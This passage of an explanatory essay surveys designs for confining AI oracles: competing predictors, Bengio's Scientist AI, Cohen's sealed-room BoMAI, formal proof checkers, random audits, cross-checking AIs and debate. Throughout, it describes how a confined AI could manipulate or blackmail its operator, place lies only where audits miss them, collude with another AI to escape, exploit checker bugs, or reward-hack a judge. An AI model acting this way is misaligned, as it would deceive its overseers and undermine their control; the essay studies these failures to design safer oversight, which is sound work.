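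Hudson also trained small models in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, deliberately letting them learn from their effect on the decision-maker's choices. Models without competition became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate about actions overall. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early with these models, but kept improving when models competed. Competition also removed manipulation from models that had already learned it, in one version faster than removing the opportunity to manipulate did.

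The theory assumes that the predictors have the same information and that each aims only to maximize its score. Two oracles that both aimed to escape could still cooperate. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe this danger for oracles that each supply half of a message.

Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions that need only one forecaster. The first rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. This requires people to put numbers on everything they care about, and it gives the forecaster the stake in the outcome that the counterfactual oracle was meant to remove. The second subtracts from each penalty an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero for either alloy, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying about A, although it still isn't penalized for the lie if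 nobody tests A. The estimate needs at least two results for each option people try, which is possible when an engineer can test a dozen samples of an alloy but not for a one-time event such as a bank's failure.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

These scoring schemes assume an oracle that tries to maximise its reward. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead wants to train a predictor with no preferences, called Scientist AI. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which introduced the design, dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals and few ways to act.

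Its predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns a probability that the statement is true. Before training, a separate process sorts the data into facts and communication acts. Direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the process records a company's statement that its product is safe as evidence that the company said so. The predictor still has to judge from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

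This is meant to stop the predictor from learning to imitate the people whose writing it reads. A language model trained on flattering letters learns to write flattery, while a predictor trained on records of the same letters should learn that people flatter each other and when they do it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes facts that might account for what people said, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Supervisors can then inspect the proposed reasons as well as the final probability.

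Bengio and colleagues' ban on training from the consequences of an answer also covers indirect signals. For example, developers must not release several versions of the predictor and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best, because this might select the version best at making its forecasts come true.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks. In the bank example, it could estimate the probability of a run after each possible announcement, and it would find that 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. Ordinary software around the predictor then chooses among them by written rules that people can audit. If the rules favour the lowest risk, the newspaper announces 10%. The announcement still affects what happens to the bank, but the people who wrote the rules made the choice, and others can object to it.

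The same software can withhold an answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio set up to develop the design, describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause serious harm, so the software returns no prediction.

The proposal gained a formal safety argument in 2026, but its main assumptions remain untested. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test them, and says that the organisation plans to use the predictor to block harmful actions by other AI systems. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reports that the research had made Bengio more optimistic about humanity's future "by a big margin". Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting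 of data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for doing it. They also don't plan to start from an existing language model, so developers would have to train a competitive predictor from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the same mathematics could be used to build an agent, which would go well beyond a confined oracle.

### Could goals arise anyway?

Training on past data can't distinguish an honest predictor from one that says whatever will come true once people hear it. Both get the same scores because their answers can't change the past. They behave differently only after release. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues expect a system trained this way to keep acting as if its answers had no effect. Hudson is less confident, and lists this problem as one of four ways manipulation could arise without anyone rewarding it. The others are a model that searches for high-scoring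 answers, competition that favours manipulative systems, and training methods unlike today's. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, artificial cases to the data in which a prediction does affect its outcome, so that the two kinds of predictor would score differently during training.

The predictor might also develop a goal of its own while learning to predict. The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' paper limits the chance of this:

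chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If predictors with random, untrained settings are grouped by the size of their errors, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

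Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would require either very large errors or many false reassurances that fit together, and a random predictor is very unlikely to produce either. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards harm and so should not favor the dangerous predictors.

I find the argument about *R* more convincing than the one about *C*. The false reassurances need not be separate accidents, because a single hidden goal could produce them all. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with such a goal would still be rare, and that its false answers would increase its training error. But the theorem does not rule out the possibility that goal-pursuing networks also predict better. Training would then favour them, and *C* could be very large.

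The theorem covers only large or coordinated errors, but one modestly wrong estimate could be enough to get a confined AI network access. Supervisors also can't count on catching every problem by reading the Explainer's reasons, because the predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. *AI Safety* therefore recommends supplementing the predictor's assessments with other controls that are at least partly independent of it.

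## What changes if the supervisor is sealed in a room with the AI?

Unlike Bengio's predictor, which would have no goals, the AI that Cohen and colleagues propose tries to get the highest score it can. They arrange its surroundings so that nothing outside a single room can raise that score. They call the design Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. "Myopic" means that it tries to maximize only its score in the current episode.

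The operator still reads, answers and scores BoMAI's text as in the alloy example, but does so locked in a sealed room with the computer. Each episode has a time limit and a fixed number of steps, each worth up to one point. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero for every remaining step. If the operator leaves after five steps of a twenty-step episode, the AI loses up to 15 points. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and the door locks again.

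Cohen and colleagues describe a room they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls. A metal cage around the outside blocks radio signals. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't touch the machine, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. They think the operator's job would still be much safer than a coal miner's. The hardest signal to block is vibration through the support that holds up the glass box. They would dampen the vibration and then mask what remains with random noise. They also consider whether the operator could send a message by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only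 about one every few years.

### Why outside power would be useless

The argument that BoMAI would not seek power has four steps:

1. The AI chooses its words only to raise its score in the current episode.
2. Its words can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves the room.
3. By the time the operator can leave, the episode is over and every score is fixed.
4. So nothing the AI could bring about outside would raise the score it cares about.

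Most reward-seeking AIs would have a reason to take over whatever determines their reward. BoMAI could perhaps persuade an engineer to connect it to the internet later, but the connection would come too late to increase its reward in the current episode.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, BoMAI is rewarded for answers that people read, so it can also do tasks that only a person can judge.

BoMAI learns from everything it has seen in past episodes, including what earlier operators were willing to believe. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the text in its place so that it can learn from the results. This is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor, and the probability falls towards zero as it runs out of things to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually scores at least as well as the mentor would.

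In the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) offered cash prizes for objections to an early draft. When asked why the AI doesn't explore by itself, Cohen replied that an AI exploring by itself would try every strategy a computer could carry out, including those of dangerous AIs.

### The memory cell

The four steps describe how the room really works, but the AI acts on what it believes. It has to learn how the room works from experience, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it could learn the wrong thing.

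Suppose the operator types 0.7 and the computer stores 0.7 in a memory cell. The AI might conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is whatever number the cell ends up holding. If nobody has tampered with the cell, both beliefs fit every past episode equally well. But under the second belief, power over the outside world would still be useful, because the AI could gain by tricking the operator into leaving the room and starting some process that changes the 0.7 to a 1.

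More experience of the same kind can't settle the question, because both beliefs predict the same things. What matters is how much weight each had at the start. BoMAI considers a huge number of world-models, which are programs that predict what it will see and how it will score, and it plans using the most probable one. Cohen and colleagues give each model a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ,

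where ℓ is the amount of memory the model may use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. Memory used between episodes costs nothing.

If a model's reward is what the operator types, the model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, then simulate what happened there. If the reward instead depends on the cell's later contents, the model has to simulate the outside world before it can predict the reward, which should take more memory during the episode. If the second model needs twenty extra bits and β is one-half, it starts with about a millionth of the first model's weight, all else being equal.

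### What the proof covers

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if, in that model, an episode's rewards don't depend on any outside events caused by the AI's actions in that episode. Under their Eventual Benignity theorem, designers can make the memory penalty severe enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, BoMAI always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards.

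The theorem depends on the Space Requirements assumption that any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model. The rationale is that modelling a room and the world around it takes more memory than modelling the room alone. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared neural networks that had done well on ten simulated control tasks. The networks' widest layers had 8 to 24 units for tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for the two tasks with 24 variables.

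This is weak support, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The networks handled different tasks, whereas the assumption compares two models of the same room. The fourfold difference between the two largest networks also shows that something besides the number of variables affects the result.

An objection to an assumption in the early draft also applies here. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* pointed out that an operator choosing a score thinks about what will happen after the episode. To predict the score, the AI may have to model the outside future anyway, which would reduce the extra memory a non-benign model needs. Cohen replied that no operator would imagine everything outside the room that matters, so modelling the actual future would still take more memory.

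Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for objecting that some of the simplest programs that predict BoMAI's observations might work by simulating a world with intelligent inhabitants. The inhabitants could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on them, then make false predictions that led it to manipulate its operator. The early draft penalised slow programs, and Cohen argued that this would put such elaborate ones at a disadvantage. The later memory penalty penalises simulating a civilisation during an episode but not between episodes, so it is unclear whether the new penalty would exclude these programs.

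Each time such a program makes a false prediction, it becomes less probable, so it can cause trouble only a finite number of times. But the theorem sets no upper bound on that number, which is what "asymptotically" means in the paper's title. The proof shows that bad episodes eventually stop, but not when, and a single one might be enough for a disaster.

Cohen and colleagues can offer only an informal argument about the early period. They expect the AI to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans involving it. This is plausible for an AI that starts with no knowledge, but a language model has already read a large part of what people have written, so it would know a lot about the outside world before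 it learned that opening the door ends its reward.

Nobody can run BoMAI in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope it will guide practical designs, as minimax, a simple method of planning ahead in games, preceded the program AlphaZero. An organisation could build the room and apply the scoring rule to an existing system, but the proof would not apply, because BoMAI maximises its score for the episode by definition, while a trained network might have learned a different goal.

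### Would the room hold?

Some commenters on the forum post doubted that any room could hold a superintelligent AI. One asked about the power supply, the cooling and the air. Cohen would put the power supply inside the inner wall, limit how much power the computer can draw, and give the operator an oxygen tank and perhaps some ice on the floor. The commenter replied that the AI might understand physics better than the room's designers, and so find a channel they didn't know existed.

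This commenter also posed a dilemma: if the AI has no incentive to get out, the room needn't be secure, and if it can't get out, the AI needn't be safe. But BoMAI lacks an incentive to affect the outside world only because the room is secure, so a leak could give it both the incentive and the means. The leak would have to be unusual, because the AI gains nothing from sending a signal out unless the effects come back and raise its score before time runs out.

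One commenter argued that the AI's ability to persuade the operator keeps everyone else safe. If persuasion is the easiest way to a perfect score, the AI has no need to try anything harder, but choosing operators who are difficult to persuade might push it to look for a flaw in the room's security. Cohen disagreed, because a secure room has no such flaw. If the room might not be secure, the commenter has a point, and an organisation should not assume that a tougher operator makes the whole arrangement safer.

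### Harm without ambition

If the theorem's assumptions hold, BoMAI eventually has no incentive to affect the world outside the room. Its answers still affect that world, and BoMAI would be useless if they didn't. The engineer leaves with new beliefs about alloys and acts on them. If BoMAI convinced her of something false because it sounded good, the bridge she designs may fail. BoMAI would have had no incentive to cause that failure or to prevent it.

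Cohen and colleagues concede that BoMAI "has an incentive to provide a convincing solution". The solution has to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Approval training gives a chatbot the same incentive, and sealing the room does not weaken it. Paul Christiano, who raised the problem on the forum, argued that people who relied on such a system would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers.

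Dai objected to calling an AI "benign" if it would manipulate its operator for a higher score. In the title, Cohen replaced the word with "unambitious", which describes what the proof shows, but the theorem kept its old name.

Dai also worried that the AI might convince the operator of a worldview in which it deserves the highest score, and that she might want to spread that view after leaving the room. If the view were persuasive enough, it could do lasting damage even though the AI never aimed at anything beyond her score. Cohen thought a catastrophe of this kind unlikely, since the AI would not be trying to cause one and very few ideas could do so by accident. That is a good reason to expect fewer catastrophes than from an AI that seeks power. It is less reassuring about ordinary false beliefs, because an AI that scores well by sounding right will produce them whenever the truth is harder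 to find or less appealing.

The room also takes away some of the operator's defences. Inside it, the engineer has to score an answer before she can put a sample in the freezer, ask a colleague or sleep on it. An organisation could let her bring test equipment, but Cohen and colleagues assume in their security argument that the glass box contains only a person and some clothes. For tasks that a machine can check, Cohen suggests replacing the operator with an automatic scoring system.

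The penalty for opening the door can distort answers too. Dai imagined an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and BoMAI would earn no reward for the remaining steps. Operators could largely remove this incentive by giving one score for the whole episode at whatever point they choose, as a commenter suggested and Cohen accepted.

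### Learning from bad answers

Cohen and colleagues argue that a deceived operator is not a catastrophe, so people can keep adjusting the arrangement until it works. If a convincing proposal turns out to be faulty, the team understands the problem better and asks for a new proposal. In the next episode, it asks for the best argument that this new proposal will fail. If the argument is persuasive, the team is better prepared to judge the next one. Cohen gives the example of a cancer researcher who tests each of the AI's ideas outside the room and returns having learned something even from the worthless ones.

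The episode boundary helps because BoMAI has already received its score for the first proposal. It has no reason to defend that proposal and will attack it as readily as anyone else's. But it will also attack good work, because critiques, like proposals, score well by being convincing. The team may need a critique of the critique, and then a reply to that.

Dai pointed out that the number of arguments to check grows exponentially. If a proposal raises three plausible objections, each objection has three plausible replies, and so on for five rounds, there are 363 arguments to examine. Cohen accepted this but expected the operators to get better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, until the AI could convince them most easily by being right. A commenter replied that the AI might keep finding new weaknesses in the operators' judgement. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence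 and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, suggest sealing two competing AIs in the room so that each exposes the other's errors.

Repetition helps only if someone discovers the errors. If an alloy cracks, the engineer learns something about the AI that recommended it. But if BoMAI persuades a foundation to reject a good project, nobody may ever find out, and the foundation's staff will return to the room with the same mistaken belief and more confidence in it.

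Even when errors come to light, each correction can carry risk. Dai argued that blocking one form of manipulation and trying again gives the AI another chance to find a worse one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm over fifty attempts would be about 40%. Cohen proposed adding a second person to the room who watches the operator and can reduce the AI's score to zero at any sign of manipulation. This would make crude manipulation riskier for the AI, but the observer would have to recognise it from the operator's behaviour, and an operator who has just been misled by a plausible argument may look like one who has learned something.

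### Could the AI make threats?

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a perfect score. Since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to prevent the damage after getting that score.

They answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so it could not carry out the threat if the operator did not act on anything learned in the room. They add that a threat to destroy humanity would probably not be the AI's most believable option.

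This works best when the threat is explicit. Suppose BoMAI gives the engineer a furnace design, says the design contains a dangerous flaw, and offers to identify the flaw in return for full marks. She can throw the design away, losing one episode's work, and a standing rule to discard everything after a threat would make threats pointless. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could also become the AI's agent without knowing it. She would then have to ignore everything she had read, including the answer she wanted, to be certain of doing nothing harmful.

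### Scoring what the operator learns

Cohen and colleagues also propose a version of BoMAI in which people do not score the AI's answers. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of an event and enters the probability, *c*, that it will happen. The AI's reward is log(*c*) if the event happens and log(1 − *c*) if it doesn't.

Suppose BoMAI assigns an alloy a 90% chance of passing a test. If the engineer ends the episode thinking the chance is 50%, the AI's expected score is −0.69. If its explanation raises her estimate to 90%, the expected score is −0.33. If it oversells the alloy and she says 99%, the expected score falls to −0.47. The AI therefore does best when her estimate matches its own.

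The AI can forecast the outcome from a log of past events and their results instead of waiting for the event. It uses a method that assumes the AI's words can't affect the log, which keeps it from trying to make events turn out as the operator predicted. The room is still necessary because without it the AI could gain by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

This is a better incentive than a score for sounding right, since an operator who believes something false will usually predict worse. But an operator can predict well without understanding much. In a forum post about an earlier version of the idea, Cohen noted that under a simple scoring rule the AI might tell a drug researcher to bet against every drug, because most fail. It might also respond to a question about cancer by teaching economics, if the operator's predictions were worst there. As a remedy, Cohen suggested choosing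 events related to the question. Even then, the score can reward only beliefs that some recorded event will eventually test, which may exclude an engineer's view of how far to trust the AI.

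## Can people check answers they could not have produced?

Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. Few people could say which two primes multiply to make 8,633, but most could confirm the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. If all of a confined AI's answers were this easy to check, its supervisors would hardly need to worry about how persuasive it was.

Formal proofs come closest to this ideal. A formal proof spells out every step in a language strict enough that a small program, called a proof checker, can confirm that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Unless the checker has a bug, an AI can't get a false theorem past it, no matter how much the AI knows about the engineer who runs it.

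### An oracle that only proves theorems

Yudkowsky's "ZF provability oracle" is a thought experiment that relies on checking answers people could not have produced. ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. Supervisors write down a theorem, the AI sends a proof to a checker, and the checker reports only whether the proof is valid. Nobody reads the proof, so nothing hidden in it can influence anyone.

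As in Christiano's scheme, supervisors can rely on a "yes" from the AI but can't treat its silence as a "no". If they submit forty theorems, each stating that a particular chip design does what it should, the AI can't get a faulty design approved, but it can choose to prove only the theorem about the sound design it prefers.

A bigger drawback is that formal proof can settle few important questions. For example, no one can prove from axioms whether an alloy will crack in the cold. Formal proof is more useful for software and computer hardware, because engineers can state exactly what a program or chip should do.

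Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, suggest starting with narrower tools. They regard computer algebra systems, which solve equations and work out integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics. These systems give answers without proofs, so they want to connect them to theorem provers. Otherwise, they warn, a more general AI might exploit flaws in its mathematical component to give people answers that are hard to verify. In 2017 a major obstacle was that writing a formal proof often took more effort than writing even the most rigorous proof on paper. AI systems now write formal proofs, some of which are far too long for anyone to read.

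### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). No paper accompanied it, and Alpöge's explanation was that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

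One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two separate programs confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

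On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein found that it proves the same theorems, and six checkers accepted it.

Using several checkers matters because a single one can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the invalid proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving a short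 version of the false proof.

They also added more checkers. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) says that Claude wrote con-leche and the proof about it under heavy human supervision. So Claude helped write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that checked it. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's own kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

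Breitner, who supervised that work, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). A confined AI that wanted to deceive its supervisors would have a reason to try, so the supervisors should use several checkers and keep them up to date.

### What the checkers leave to people

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement says what they meant. Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A straightforward way to write this in Lean lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version of the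 theorem is false.

An expert would spot this mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. The essential definitions alone take about 5,600 lines, and an AI wrote them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated ones. He also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, and OpenAI had never said that it did.

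The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of it well before the proof existed, and experts had vetted the one in Mathlib. Supervisors of a confined AI could likewise write and check the statement themselves before asking for a proof. This is harder with practical questions. Suppose an engineer wants proof that a control program will never let a furnace exceed 1,600 degrees. If she means Fahrenheit but the program measures Celsius, the furnace could melt even though the proof is valid.

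A valid formal proof also does not guarantee that the AI's explanation of it is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised this as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

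Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The theorem is still correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written proof is wrong. But the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is right, so a supervisor who learns from it has to check it separately.

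Proofs can also be correct without teaching anyone much. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide to the Riemann proof. The guide reached 265 pages within two days and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, but it doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Until then, mathematicians can use the result, but they can't understand why it is true or judge where else the method would work.

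### Random checks

Most answers can't be formally proved, so supervisors might check a random sample instead. Suppose an AI gets 0.3% of its answers wrong. The chance that 1,000 random checks all find correct answers is

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 0.3%. To get equally good evidence that it is below one in a million, supervisors would need about three million checks.

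Even a very low error rate can be unsafe if the AI chooses where to put its errors. Suppose it gives 100,000 answers and supervisors check 1,000 of them at random:

| Wrong answers among 100,000 | Chance that 1,000 random checks find none |
| --- | --- |
| 300 | 5% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 1 | 99% |

If the AI lies in only three answers, all about whether to loosen its confinement, the audit will almost certainly miss all three. The audit results would correctly suggest that the AI is very accurate overall, and supervisors might then trust it more on the questions where it lies.

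Supervisors could check every answer about confinement and sample the rest. This helps if they can tell which answers are dangerous, but a recommendation to install another sensor may look like routine engineering. They also have to finish checking an answer before anyone acts on it.

Some answers can't be checked at all. If supervisors can test claims about alloys but not claims about long-term research strategy, any random sample they check will contain only claims about alloys. An AI that recognises this can be honest about alloys and lie about strategy.

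Audits can also deter lying. If the AI gains one point from a successful lie, loses 100 when an audit catches it, and faces a 1% chance of an audit, then by lying it loses slightly more on average than it gains. But the penalty works only if the AI cares about points. If it expects a single lie to get it out of confinement, supervisors may have no penalty large enough to deter it.

### Asking a second AI

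When supervisors can't check an answer themselves, they can ask another AI the same question. If two AIs each get 5% of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one question in 400.

But their errors may be related. Suppose that on 4% of questions, both AIs give the same wrong answer, one that people find appealing. On the remaining questions, each makes unrelated errors 1% of the time. Each AI still gets about 5% of questions wrong, but both are now wrong on about 4%, and when both are wrong they nearly always give the same answer.

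This could easily happen with real models, because developers train many of them on similar text and then reward them for answers that people approve of. Avoiding this preference training may not be enough, since Yang and colleagues found that three open models had most of their sycophancy before it began. Supervisors can improve the comparison by using models from different developers.

Experiments with AI judges suggest that using a mix of models improves a panel's accuracy more than adding judges does. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of AI models read arguments for two conflicting statements, choose one, and then discuss their choices. The instructions gave some judges true beliefs about the subject and others false ones. In seven-judge panels drawn from five models, accuracy rose from 58% before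 discussion to 64% afterward. In panels of seven copies of one model, it fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. Expanding the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

In discussions among copies, judges in the minority were also more likely to give up a right answer (16.5% of the time) than to correct a wrong one (8.6%). In mixed panels, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the variety of models may not be the only reason they did better.

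Disagreement between AIs shows supervisors which answers to check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes difficult questions on which two expert models disagree and has the models try to resolve the disagreement together, instead of each defending a fixed side. Neither approach helps when both models give the same appealing wrong answer, because nobody will notice a problem. Two AIs that are both trying to escape might also agree on purpose.

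### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training two AIs to argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The judge only has to decide which AI has the better case, not find the answer. If one debater makes a false claim, the other can win by exposing it. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute. Cohen and colleagues' AI in the sealed room criticises proposals in separate episodes, whereas the judge in a debate hears both sides before deciding.

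In theory, the judge may need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how many bits of a debate a judge has to inspect. Suppose that the answer depends on a calculation with about a million simple steps, each of which combines two bits into one. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob either accepts her work or names one step that he says is wrong.
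3. The judge reads which step Bob chose, which takes 20 bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's result for that step and the two bits that went into it, then checks whether they match.

The judge has read 23 bits. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can point to it. If all her steps are right, Bob can't name one that fails the check. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for any problem that debate can settle efficiently.

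The proof assumes that the debaters can solve any problem and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also requires steps that are definitely right or wrong. An engineer could use this method to check a long calculation of the stress in a bridge, but not to decide whether a research programme is promising, because nobody knows how to break that judgement into such steps.

### What happens when people judge debates

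Carro and colleagues also tested debate on 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for conflicting statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. For comparison, another group questioned a single AI that argued for one of the two statements.

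| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI argues for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, each person judges alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but people who judged alone were still only slightly more accurate than chance, which was 50%. Carro and colleagues got more accurate results by combining individual judgements into votes, without any discussion among the judges. In a separate group that did discuss the debates, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. An organisation might therefore benefit from collecting its engineers' verdicts before they talk to each other.

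Judges' confidence also indicated how likely they were to be right. In the pooled results, judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Supervisors could act on confident verdicts and test the others, as long as a persuasive AI hasn't also learned to make people confident.

AI judges benefited less consistently. When given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An organisation that wants to save its supervisors' time by having a weaker AI judge the debates should first test that AI on questions with known answers.

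In this experiment, nobody trained the debaters to win. Such training could make debaters better at exposing errors, but it could also teach them to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge rated the answer correct. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to convince the judge that wrong answers were correct.

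In debate training, the same model also played a critic that tried to show the solution was wrong. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% when researchers rewarded the model for truly correct answers. Accuracy under debate training also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability may matter more than the two-point gain, because supervisors who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop ordinary training at its peak.

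Debate training worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary tests without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, partly by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words solved this problem, though they could also prevent the critic from explaining a complicated error. A limit may also help when the judge is human, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI was less persuasive to people when its replies were slower and shorter.

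Oversight becomes harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success became less likely in all four games as the AI grew stronger. Kenton and colleagues found that adding a rebuttal from the solution's author could make up for a weaker judge in their mathematics problems. Nobody knows how far this would work for a judge facing an AI much more capable than any person.

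### Chess advice from a possible enemy

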